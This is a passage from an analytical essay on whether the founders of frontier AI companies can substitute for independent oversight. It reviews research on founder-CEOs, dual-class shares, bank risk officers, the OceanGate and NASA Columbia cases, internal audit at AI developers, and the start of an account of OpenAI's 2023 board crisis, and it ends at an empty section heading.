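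This leaves enforcement largely to the trustees and directors. Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's mission alignment team, has said that Anthropic's mechanisms are untested. He worked for a competitor, but his point is fair, because the trust has not publicly overruled the founders, though it has appointed directors and reportedly helped with one cautious decision. Its defenders can reply that a veto may work without being used, because founders who expect a refusal will hold a dangerous model back. But an outsider would see the same thing if the trustees were too deferential to refuse. OpenAI's old board did use its power when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", so the company still depends on personal commitment, though no longer only the founders'.

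## Evidence on how founders handle risk

For decades, economists have compared founder-led companies with others, mostly to find out whether founders are good for shareholders. Their results show how boldly founders invest, how accurate their forecasts are and what they will give up to stay in control. There is far less evidence on whether people outside a company are safer when a founder runs it.

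### Value and investment

*Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2009) examines whether founders make companies more valuable or simply tend to stay at valuable ones. A 2005 draft of the paper covers 321 Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1999, 50 of which had a founder as CEO for at least part of that time. The researchers measured value by Tobin's Q, which they calculated as a company's market value divided by its book value. In a simple comparison, a company with the average Q of 2.05 would have a Q about 0.37 (18%) lower if its CEO was not a founder.

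To separate cause from effect, the researchers used the fact that dead founders cannot be CEOs. A founder's death probably has little to do with the company's performance years later. If companies with living founders are worth more, after adjusting for age and size, the likely reason is that some of those founders are still in charge. The researchers also used the number of founders, since a company that started with several is more likely to have one available. With this method, the estimated effect roughly doubled to 0.78. Another version of the method gave an estimate so large that they doubted it.

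*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) studied 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder as CEO in at least one year. It found that Tobin's Q was 12.7% higher when the same company was run by its founder rather than a successor. Founders also spent about 22% more on research and development and 38% more on capital projects. Equal investments in all the founder-led companies would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% after adjusting for many other differences between companies and their CEOs.

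The high spending on research is what we would expect from a steward who plans decades ahead. Safety research also takes a long time to produce benefits, if it produces any, so the spending is modest evidence in founders' favor. But someone who simply enjoys taking risks would also spend heavily, and would behave very differently from a steward when a model failed a safety test. Founder-led companies were riskier to own. The annual volatility of their share prices, a measure of how widely they swing, averaged 50%, compared with 38% at other companies. Founder-led companies were also younger and had fewer assets, which probably explains part of the difference.

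Selection could distort all of these results. If boards keep founders whose companies do well and replace the rest, founders will look better than they are. But Adams and colleagues found that good performance made founders in their sample more likely to leave. Perhaps founders prefer to hand over a company when it is doing well, or can more easily choose their successor then.

Another selection problem, survivorship bias, is harder to dismiss. Adams and colleagues took the companies in the 1998 Fortune 500 and traced their histories back, so every founder they studied had built, or helped to build, a company that became very large. Founders whose gambles had destroyed their companies before then could not appear in the sample. If founders take bigger risks than hired managers, a sample of survivors will contain the gambles that succeeded and few of those that failed.

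### Harm that share prices leave out

Even a perfect study of shareholder returns would leave out harm to people outside the company, which could be what matters most about a dangerous product. Suppose 100 founders each run a company worth 1 unit, and each makes a bet with a 90% chance of doubling the company's value and a 10% chance of wiping it out. On average, 90 companies gain 1 unit and 10 lose 1, so an investor who owns all of them makes 80. If each failure also does 10 units of harm to people outside the company, the total harm is 100, and the bets leave the world 20 units worse off. Someone who looked only at returns would see the gain of 80 and conclude that founders take risks well.

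Investors can also tolerate a few founders failing badly because they can spread their money across many, but the public cannot spread its risk this way if a single release could be catastrophic.

Research on misconduct, product recalls and workplace injuries comes closer to measuring harm, but little of it compares founders with hired managers. In *Causes and Consequences of Earnings Manipulation* (1996), Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney examined companies that the US securities regulator had accused of overstating their profits. Those companies were more likely than similar ones to have a founder as CEO. They were also more likely to have a board dominated by management and less likely to have an audit committee, so it is hard to separate the founders' influence from the effect of weak oversight. Either explanation gives some reason to doubt that a founder can substitute for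 independent oversight.

The evidence on recalls is more favorable to founders. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak studied companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. CEOs who received more of their pay in stock options, which reward a rise in share price more than they punish a fall, later had more product safety problems. The link was weaker for founders. This fits the claim that money has less influence on how carefully founders behave, but it doesn't mean that they had fewer recalls overall.

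The evidence on injuries is more indirect. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) that injury rates were higher at companies that had only just met or beaten analysts' profit forecasts. Apparently some managers cut corners on safety to avoid disappointing investors. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss should feel less of that pressure, although Caskey and Ozel did not test whether founders do better.

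### Overconfidence

In the release example, a founder who gave full weight to harm still released a dangerous model after underestimating the risk. So it matters whether founders are more likely than other managers to make overly optimistic estimates.

*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) looked for signs of overconfidence among CEOs of American companies in the S&P 1500 index from 2008 to 2012. Founders appeared more confident than professional CEOs on all four measures. They used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and the companies' performance did not seem to explain the difference. They were more likely to issue profit forecasts that turned out too high. They also tended to hold on to stock options they could have cashed in at a profit, which implies they expected the shares to rise further.

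The tone of a tweet is weak evidence of overconfidence because cheerfulness may be good marketing. Profit forecasts are better evidence because they can be compared with actual profits. Option holdings are also useful because they put the CEO's own money behind the optimism. But Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021) compared measures like these with detailed personality assessments of CEOs and found that both the option and forecast measures were also related to lower ability. Some of the founders whom Lee and colleagues classed as overconfident may just have been worse at forecasting, which would also be a reason to doubt their estimates of risk.

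*Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, a survey of Chinese CEOs, found that founders took more risks than hired CEOs. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence. The link between founder status and risk-taking was weaker when the CEO also chaired the board, although critics of concentrated power would have expected it to be stronger.

There is some evidence that outsiders can correct overconfidence. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Overconfident CEOs Are More Likely to Get Sued* (2018) reports that overconfident CEOs, whether or not they were founders, were 33% more likely than others to face a shareholder lawsuit. Being sued then made them less confident and led them to take less risk. A lawsuit comes after the damage, but an overseer who could challenge the CEO before a release might have a similar effect with much less harm.

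None of these researchers measured founders' confidence about safety. A founder could be too optimistic about next year's profits but realistic about the risk of biological weapons, especially if they started the company because they thought AI was dangerous. Still, a release decision involves forecasts about both business and safety, and a founder who is habitually optimistic about the first would probably carry at least some of that optimism into the second.

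### The price founders pay for control

Founders of young companies often have to choose between keeping control and attracting money and talent. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, studied this choice using surveys of 6,130 American startups between 2005 and 2012. A startup scored one point if a founder was still CEO and another if insiders still controlled the board. Having one point less was associated with a valuation 17.1% higher when Wasserman followed the same startups over time, and 22.0% higher when comparing all of them. The pattern was strongest in startups at least three years old.

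Giving up control may not have caused all of that difference. Venture capitalists demand board seats and prefer startups that are about to grow, so a founder may lose control and the startup may gain value because it already had good prospects. Wasserman's comparison over time accounts for anything fixed about a company, such as a good original idea, but not for improvements in its prospects.

This result and the finding that founders make large companies more valuable can both be true if most founders struggle as a company grows and only the unusually able ones are still in charge when it reaches the Fortune 500. Anthropic's founders may well be among the unusually able ones.

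Wasserman's examples may be more relevant to oversight than the averages. One founder, Lew Cirne, lost his job as CEO of his first company after giving investors three of its five board seats. At his next company he kept control of the board and remained CEO, even at the expense of building a more valuable company. People like Cirne will give up a lot of money to avoid being overruled. So a promise to give up money, like the one Anthropic's founders have made, is weak evidence that a founder would accept being overruled.

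### Extra votes for founders

A dual-class company has at least two kinds of shares with different voting power, which usually lets founders keep control after selling most of the company. The full figures in Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, are less impressive than the strong returns of dual-class technology companies, which supporters of Anthropic's structure can cite. The figures cover 9,253 American companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. The returns in the table are averages over the first three years, measured against shares in companies of similar size and valuation.

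| Type of company | Share structure | Companies | Return compared with similar shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Dual-class | 309 | +18.6 points |
| Technology | Single-class | 3,025 | −2.4 points |
| Other | Dual-class | 615 | −12.1 points |
| Other | Single-class | 5,304 | −13.8 points |

Outside technology, extra votes made almost no difference. Within technology, the dual-class and single-class companies come largely from different periods. Ritter's yearly counts imply that 48% of the dual-class companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. Matching each company with similar shares adjusts for general market movements but not for changes in the kind of company that goes public, and a young software firm in 1985 was a very different investment from one in 2020.

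Any benefit also seems to fade as companies age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, compared American companies from 1980 to 2019 and found that investors valued dual-class companies more highly at first, possibly because of their founders' vision and leadership, but that this advantage tended to disappear. An earlier version of the research found that this happened about six years after listing, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Dual-class firms have higher market valuations near time of IPO*. The researchers suspect the cause is a widening gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. An insider with most of the votes but few of the shares can waste the company's money while other people bear most of the cost.

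Anthropic's founders already hold a much larger share of the votes than of the company. Lichtenberg reported that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, which works out to roughly 10% of the company for all seven. They have 50.1% of the general vote. If they keep their promise to give away 80% of their shares, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the vote. By comparison, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX and has more than 80% of its votes.

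This is a reason for shareholders to worry, but it could be an improvement for the public, because a founder with a 2% stake gains less from a reckless release than one with 10%. But the smaller stake doesn't make the founder's votes any less dangerous if the founder is wrong about the risk. Adams and Ferreira observe that an arrangement that protects visionaries who are right will also protect those who are mistaken.

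Adams and Ferreira reviewed the research on dual-class shares in September 2026 and concluded, as they had in 2008, that it does not settle whether such shares raise or lower a company's value. They also collected new data on 3,290 American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025, and looked for signs that extra votes keep CEOs in their jobs. Among founders who had stepped down, those at dual-class companies had lasted 5.2 years after listing, compared with 5.4 years at single-class companies. Among companies still listed after seven years, however, 75% of founders at dual-class companies were still CEO, compared with 67% at single-class companies.

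These numbers give little support to the idea that founders use extra votes to cling to office. But they combine all departures, including those of founders who were tired or wanted to do something else. Average tenure doesn't show whether anyone can remove a founder who wants to stay and is making a dangerous mistake, which is what matters for oversight.

### Personal stakes in the 2008 crisis

People often trust founders because founders have so much to lose. The financial crisis allows a larger test of this idea, since bank CEOs entered it with very different amounts of their own money at risk. Few were founders, but if a personal stake makes people prudent, the CEOs with the most to lose should have run the safest banks.

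In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz compared the shares and options held by the CEOs of nearly 100 American banks at the end of 2006 with the banks' performance until the end of 2008. On average, the holdings were worth more than eight times what the CEO earned in a year. Banks whose CEOs had larger stakes did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. The CEOs hadn't sold their shares in advance, and they lost about $30 million each on average.

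These CEOs' failure to sell their shares suggests that most of them believed their banks were sound. A CEO who knew the bank was in danger and didn't care about the public would have sold while the price was high. Having more money at stake did not correct the CEOs' belief.

This evidence should be read cautiously for two reasons. The first is that some executives had taken out so much money before the crisis that they could lose a fortune and still be rich. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed, had together received about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales since 2000.

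Owning shares gives a CEO the same interests as other shareholders, and bank shareholders can gain from risks that would be bad for everyone else. If a risky loan pays off, they keep the profit. If it ruins the bank, they lose at most their shares, and creditors or taxpayers pay for the rest. A large shareholding might therefore have given some CEOs a rational reason to take more risk. The same could be true of an AI founder whose wealth is in the company's shares.

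### OceanGate

Stockton Rush, who co-founded OceanGate in 2009 and ran it as CEO, risked his own life on the company's product. OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan, which Rush often piloted. In December 2018 he took it alone to more than 3,900 metres. On June 18, 2023, its carbon-fibre hull collapsed during a dive, killing Rush and the four people with him.

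Rush had heard many warnings. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave him a critical inspection report. Lochridge objected that nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws, and that the company planned to rely on sensors that would detect the sound of the hull failing, perhaps only milliseconds before it collapsed. At a meeting about the report, Rush said that diving in Titan would be "one of the safest things I will ever do", according to a transcript that became public during the US Coast Guard's investigation. OceanGate dismissed Lochridge, and later sued him after he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. In March 2018 more than 30 industry members signed a letter warning that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe.

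Rush also declined to have Titan classed, which means having an independent organisation check a vessel's design, construction and testing against published standards. Most submersible operators have their vessels classed. OceanGate said in 2019 that bringing outsiders up to speed on each innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". This resembles the argument that only insiders understand a frontier AI model well enough to judge it, but outsiders understood Titan better than OceanGate did.

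Rush did respond when the evidence was unmistakable. After a crack appeared in Titan's first hull in 2019, OceanGate stopped using it and built another. The warning about the second hull was easier to explain away. In July 2022, the people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from its 80th dive. OceanGate attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in October 2025 that layers of the hull had begun to separate. Titan's sensors had recorded a change, but OceanGate's analysis of the data was flawed, so the company did not realise that it needed to take the submersible out of service, and Titan made several more dives before its last one.

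By then Rush had invested years of work and his reputation in the design. Researchers on escalation of commitment expect people in that situation to carry on. He could also point to Titan's 13 successful dives to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022. But even if each dive had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the probability of surviving all 13 would have been 0.95¹³, or about 51%. The record therefore could not show whether the submersible was safe or quite likely to kill its passengers within a couple of years. This calculation understates the danger, because the hull weakened with use. An AI company that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe has a similarly short record, and each new model is more capable than the last.

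The Coast Guard's investigators reported in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable, and they mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate processes for design, certification, maintenance and inspection. They also described a workplace where the firing of senior staff and the threat of more firings discouraged people from raising safety concerns. They concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the deaths of the other four people, and said they would have recommended referring him to federal prosecutors if he had lived. The NTSB also found that OceanGate had not tested Titan enough to know how strong it was.

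Rush bet his own life on the submersible, the strongest personal reason he could have had to judge its safety correctly, and he was still badly wrong. He lacked accurate information about the hull, and he had dismissed or turned away people who could have helped him get it. This is strong evidence against the idea that a founder's stake in the outcome is enough to protect everyone else.

Rush's case is much weaker evidence about founders who are committed to safety, because he saw safety rules as an obstacle to exploration. He told an interviewer in 2022 that "at some point, safety just is pure waste". A defender of Anthropic's founders can fairly reply that they have spent years arguing for more safety research and regulation, and that they invite outside reviewers whom Rush would have refused. Submersible engineering was also a mature field with standards that had worked for decades, whereas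 no outside body can yet certify a frontier AI model with the same confidence.

One disaster is also too little evidence to show how often founders behave like this. OceanGate is famous because Titan collapsed, while founders who listened to their engineers are rarely the subject of hearings. The investor Victor Vescovo paid for a submersible called Limiting Factor and piloted it himself to the deepest points of the oceans, far below the Titanic. Like Rush, he would have died if his hull had failed, but he had an independent organisation follow the submersible's design and testing, and it certified the vessel in 2019.

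## Evidence on whether independent risk officers reduce risk

Vescovo had an independent organisation check his submersible, and its hull never failed. This doesn't show that the check prevented a failure, because someone willing to pay for such a check was probably careful in other ways too. Research on independent risk officers has the same problem. Most of it is about banks, because many had chief risk officers before 2007 and the financial crisis showed which had taken too much risk.

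### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 large American bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. Four of their six measures were whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the CEO's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average. They used a statistical technique to combine the six measures into one index, giving the most weight to those that tended to rise and fall together.

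The researchers mainly studied tail risk, which they measured as a bank's average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the method. For an average bank, that means a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on its worst days instead of 4.7%, a useful but modest improvement.

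The index measures rank, pay and committee activity. It does not record whom the officer reported to or who could dismiss them, so it captures only part of independence. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks whose CEOs had served longer tended to have weaker risk functions. They did not study founders, but a founder who is still in charge has usually led the company since it began.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined risk officers' reporting lines and shareholders' returns at 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. But after adjusting for other features of the banks, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher than at other banks when the risk officer reported directly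 to the board, and about 28 points lower when the officer reported to the CEO.

These differences are very large, but they come from 13 banks. The researchers could find reporting lines for only 85 banks. At seven of them, the risk officer reported to the board, and at six, to the CEO. Two or three unusual banks could have produced much of the result.

In the same data, banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some comparisons they did worse. The researchers suggest that boards had pushed managers to increase shareholder value before the crisis. Directors can be independent of the CEO and still want the company to take more risk, so an overseer also needs a reason to care about the harm.

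### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

Cautious banks may be more likely to choose strong risk officers. Suppose risk officers have no effect, and 50 of 100 banks are cautious and 50 are bold. In a crisis, 10% of the cautious banks and 30% of the bold ones suffer heavy losses. If 40 cautious banks but only 10 bold ones have a strong risk officer, then 7 of the 50 banks with one suffer heavy losses (14%), compared with 13 of the 50 without one (26%). The officers would appear to have nearly halved the rate of heavy losses.

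Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture. However, a bank that becomes more cautious one year might both cut its risks and promote its risk officer. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. A change in one bank's caution cannot explain what its peers did, and the link between higher scores and lower tail risk remained. But banks of similar size may have changed in other ways at the same time. The researchers believe that both explanations are partly right.

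The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created conditions closer to an experiment. It required listed US bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell after the law passed, but they found no sign that the new committees and officers had caused the fall. One comparison gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk.

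This is good evidence that appointing a risk officer doesn't by itself make a company safer. It is less informative about strong officers, because the researchers counted any executive with "risk" in their title and could not tell who had real expertise or access to the board. The law also affected banks that had chosen not to have a risk officer, and a CEO who appoints one only because the law requires it can choose someone who won't cause trouble.

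*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks legally required to set up a risk committee did not reduce their risk afterwards. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the committee's members had more expertise. In interviews, committee chairs said they actively monitored risk, although tasks required by regulators limited their time for it. The chairs may be biased about whether their own committees did more than approve management's decisions.

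Selection may also explain this pattern, but the pattern fits the weaker claim that commitment helps oversight work. A founder who wants a strong risk committee will probably get more out of it than one who is required to have one. The pattern does not support the claim that commitment can substitute for oversight, because the willing banks all had committees.

Some researchers think risk officers can increase risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied why banks bought many more new and untested derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. They argue that the officers aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Pernell also told the University of Toronto that other managers probably became less careful because they thought someone else was handling risk. Banks that planned to expand in derivatives may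 have hired risk officers for that reason, so the officers may not have caused the increase. An AI company could still have both problems. A safety lead might gain influence by helping the company release models faster, and researchers might worry less about a model because there is a safety team.

### A second approval for risky loans

The best evidence that a separate risk reviewer can reduce risk comes from a much smaller kind of decision, whether to approve a mortgage. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers could approve most of them alone, but a risk manager also had to approve any loan that the applicant's data placed past a risk cutoff. Applicants just on either side of the cutoff were very similar, and the bank moved the cutoff during the study, so Berg could separate the risk manager's effect from differences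 between applicants. The risk manager's involvement reduced the default rate by more than 50%.

In an earlier draft, Berg explained that banks deliberately give loan officers an incentive to lend more and risk managers an incentive to avoid bad loans. Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. This official knew no more than anyone else and rarely caused a candidate's rejection, but people prepared better cases because they knew the official would challenge them.

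Berg's result is evidence against the claim, made by defenders of founder oversight, that an outsider would know too little to be useful. A reviewer who knows no more than the first decision-maker can still improve decisions by wanting something different. But a bank's risk managers can learn from experience because they find out within a few years which mortgages have gone bad, while overseers of AI get far less feedback about catastrophes. The bank's senior managers also had good reason to set the two employees against each other, since they wanted loans that would be repaid. In a founder-led AI company, the person who would have to set up this arrangement is usually one of the two parties to it.

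### Paul Moore and HBOS

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, nearly collapsed in 2008 and needed public money and a takeover by Lloyds TSB. Paul Moore, its former head of group regulatory risk, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2009 that he had warned the bank that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls and that it was growing too fast. He had lost his post in a reorganisation at the end of 2004. The new group risk director, Jo Dawson, came from the sales side and, according to Moore, had never worked as a risk manager.

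James Crosby, the CEO who removed Moore, rejected his allegations. HBOS asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate them, and KPMG sided with the bank. But KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so it had an interest in keeping the bank as a client and had already signed off its accounts. Moore brought a whistleblower claim, which HBOS settled.

Official inquiries only partly support the popular account that Moore foresaw the crisis and HBOS failed because it fired him. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards blamed the failure mainly on reckless corporate and overseas lending and on the bank's investments. The corporate division alone lost about £25 billion on bad loans. Moore's main concern was how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, so HBOS might well have failed even if he had stayed.

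The commission's account of the risk function is closer to Moore's. The commission called risk management "a cardinal area of weakness" and found that the group risk staff had lower status than the divisions they checked. Successive risk directors had too little experience of the work, and they knew that their chances of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. In 2015 the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority also reported that the group risk function had been too weak to challenge the divisions effectively.

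A risk director who hopes to run a sales division next has a reason not to block sales even if nobody threatens them, because a reputation for doing so would hurt their career. A safety lead at an AI company who wants to become head of research is in the same position. Assessing an overseer's independence therefore requires checking who can dismiss them, what job they expect to have next, and who will decide whether they get it.

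### NASA after Columbia

NASA is a closer comparison for a committed founder than HBOS, which was trying to make money. NASA had no shareholders, and its managers sincerely wanted the astronauts to come home. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch. Engineers tried several times during the flight to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

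The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam strike had. Managers were under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, and NASA's central safety office had no direct authority over them. Safety representatives said little at the meetings where managers discussed the foam strike.

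After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission gave it a similar warning and recommended an independent safety office. NASA created a formally independent office at its headquarters, but the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work, so the people doing the checking relied on the programme they checked.

The Columbia board recommended creating a technical authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The equivalent in an AI company would be to transfer the power to release a model that had failed a safety test from the product team to someone whose budget did not depend on the release.

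NASA did much of what the board asked, though it took more than one attempt. In 2003 it opened an engineering and safety centre to carry out independent reviews. It then created a technical authority under its chief engineer, who gave named engineers the power to rule on requirements. In 2006 NASA moved much of this authority to senior engineers at its centres, who still had a separate chain of command from the programme managers. A dispute can go up both chains until it reaches the administrator, who runs the agency.

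In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery because foam on the tank could still come loose. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, arguing partly that a delay would increase schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor did not take their objection further because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

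The new arrangements worked in one respect, because the person in charge heard a clear objection from people who did not work for the programme. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers' concerns never reached that level. But an independent officer can only warn if the person in charge can overrule them. At an AI company with the same arrangement, the founder could overrule the officer, as Griffin could.

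The shuttles made 22 flights after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms reduced risk. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the probability of 22 safe flights would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and inspected the shuttles in orbit, so even a longer safe record would not show how much the separate authority had contributed.

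### Internal audit at AI companies

Both NASA and HBOS had safety or risk staff, but their leaders did not address how weak those staff were. Internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model, are supposed to detect this kind of weakness. Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

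Suppose an AI company says it tests every model for its ability to help with biological weapons. An internal auditor might take the last five releases and check whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the final report left out results that were in the first draft, and whether anyone released a model before the reviewers finished. The auditor would not decide whether to release a model, but could tell the board if the safety team had raised 20 objections in a year and managers had overruled all of them.

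*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides possible audit work into three levels: the model's abilities, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and governance, which includes who can approve a release or override a safeguard. Outside organisations such as METR already test models, but the researchers found little evidence that anyone checks whether the governance works. Governance audits also cost the least and stay accurate the longest, because reporting lines change more slowly than models do. By the paper's figures, developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three more would appear before the next annual audit. A yearly audit is therefore nearly useless for checking one model's abilities, but could still be valuable for checking who overruled whom.

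Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but they can decide how. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists and give them different levels of access to sensitive information. This would ease the shortage of people who understand both auditing and frontier models.

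Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But companies that care about controls probably also hire better auditors, which is the same selection problem as with the banks. Fraud also leaves records that an auditor can read, while a badly designed safety test may look normal to anyone but a specialist.

Schuett also warns that senior management can capture internal auditors, who then serve the executives they are supposed to check. This seems common. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), and 55% said someone had told them to leave out or change an important finding. An executive can also steer auditors away from a sensitive project, ask to comment on drafts before the board sees them, or cut next year's budget. Gomez and colleagues note that independence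 is particularly hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

Reporting to the board does not necessarily solve this. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), Carolyn Strand Norman, Anna Rose and Jacob Rose asked experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. Auditors who would report to the board's audit committee rated the risk lower than those who would report to management. They seem to have feared that managers would punish them for reporting bad news directly to the board. A direct line to the board can therefore make an auditor less candid if the CEO still controls the auditor's pay and career.

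### Which conditions of independence matter most

The reporting line is one of the less certain conditions, although it is the easiest for companies to show on an organisation chart. Evidence from the 13 banks in Aebi and colleagues' study suggests that it helps, but the experiment with auditors suggests that it can backfire. A board that wants honest reports should also control the overseer's dismissal, pay and next job. The case for separate funding comes mainly from NASA, where investigators traced how the safety staff's dependence affected their work, but the size of the usual effect cannot be estimated from one organisation.

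The best-supported condition is that risky decisions should need approval from someone with different incentives. The mortgage study is the only one here that isolates the effect of such a reviewer and finds a large benefit. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing. At Berg's bank, a risky loan had to wait until the risk manager agreed. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its most capable models, so that an overseer who was busy, unsure or short of information would delay the release instead of letting it through.

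None of these studies compares risk officers with founders who started a company to make a technology safe, so they cannot show which judges risk better. But a company can have both. In Berg's study, loan officers still assessed every application, and adding a second person with different goals prevented many of the bad loans.

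## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis

Unlike a bank's risk officer, who can refuse a loan or warn the board, OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder, but four days later they agreed to take him back. The episode is the best test so far of whether overseers with full legal power can stop the founder of an AI company, though an imperfect one because the directors were not trying to block a particular model.

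### A board that investors could not vote out

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The non-profit's board still governed the whole organisation, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain, a campaign concerned with OpenAI's later restructuring, stressed that the non-profit had full control of the business and a legally enforceable duty to put its charitable mission above everything else. Investors had no vote in choosing the directors.

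Choosing and evaluating the CEO is one of a non-profit board's most important jobs, and the board may dismiss a CEO who is not advancing the mission. In 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers had hired him as an expert witness, but this part of his testimony is standard.

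OpenAI had six directors on the eve of the firing.

| Director | Position | Part in the removal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and CEO | Lost his job and his seat | Returned as CEO in November 2023 and to the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president and chair of the board | Lost his seat, then resigned from the company | Returned to the company with Altman |
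| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Voted for removal | Called for Altman's return, left the board, and left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | CEO of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Voted for removal | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre | Voted for removal | Resigned from the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for removal | Resigned from the board |

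D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were the independent directors. They held no shares in OpenAI and served without pay. They came close to meeting every condition of independence except access to information.

When OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's firing, it described most of its board as independent. That was true of the four directors who remained, but before the vote only three of the six were independent. Those three needed an insider's support to remove Altman, and they got it from Sutskever, a co-founder who owned shares.

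In sworn testimony from October 2025, partly reproduced on the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. So the board had held formal power over its founder for years, but could use it only once a few seats happened to become vacant.

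### What the directors had come to distrust

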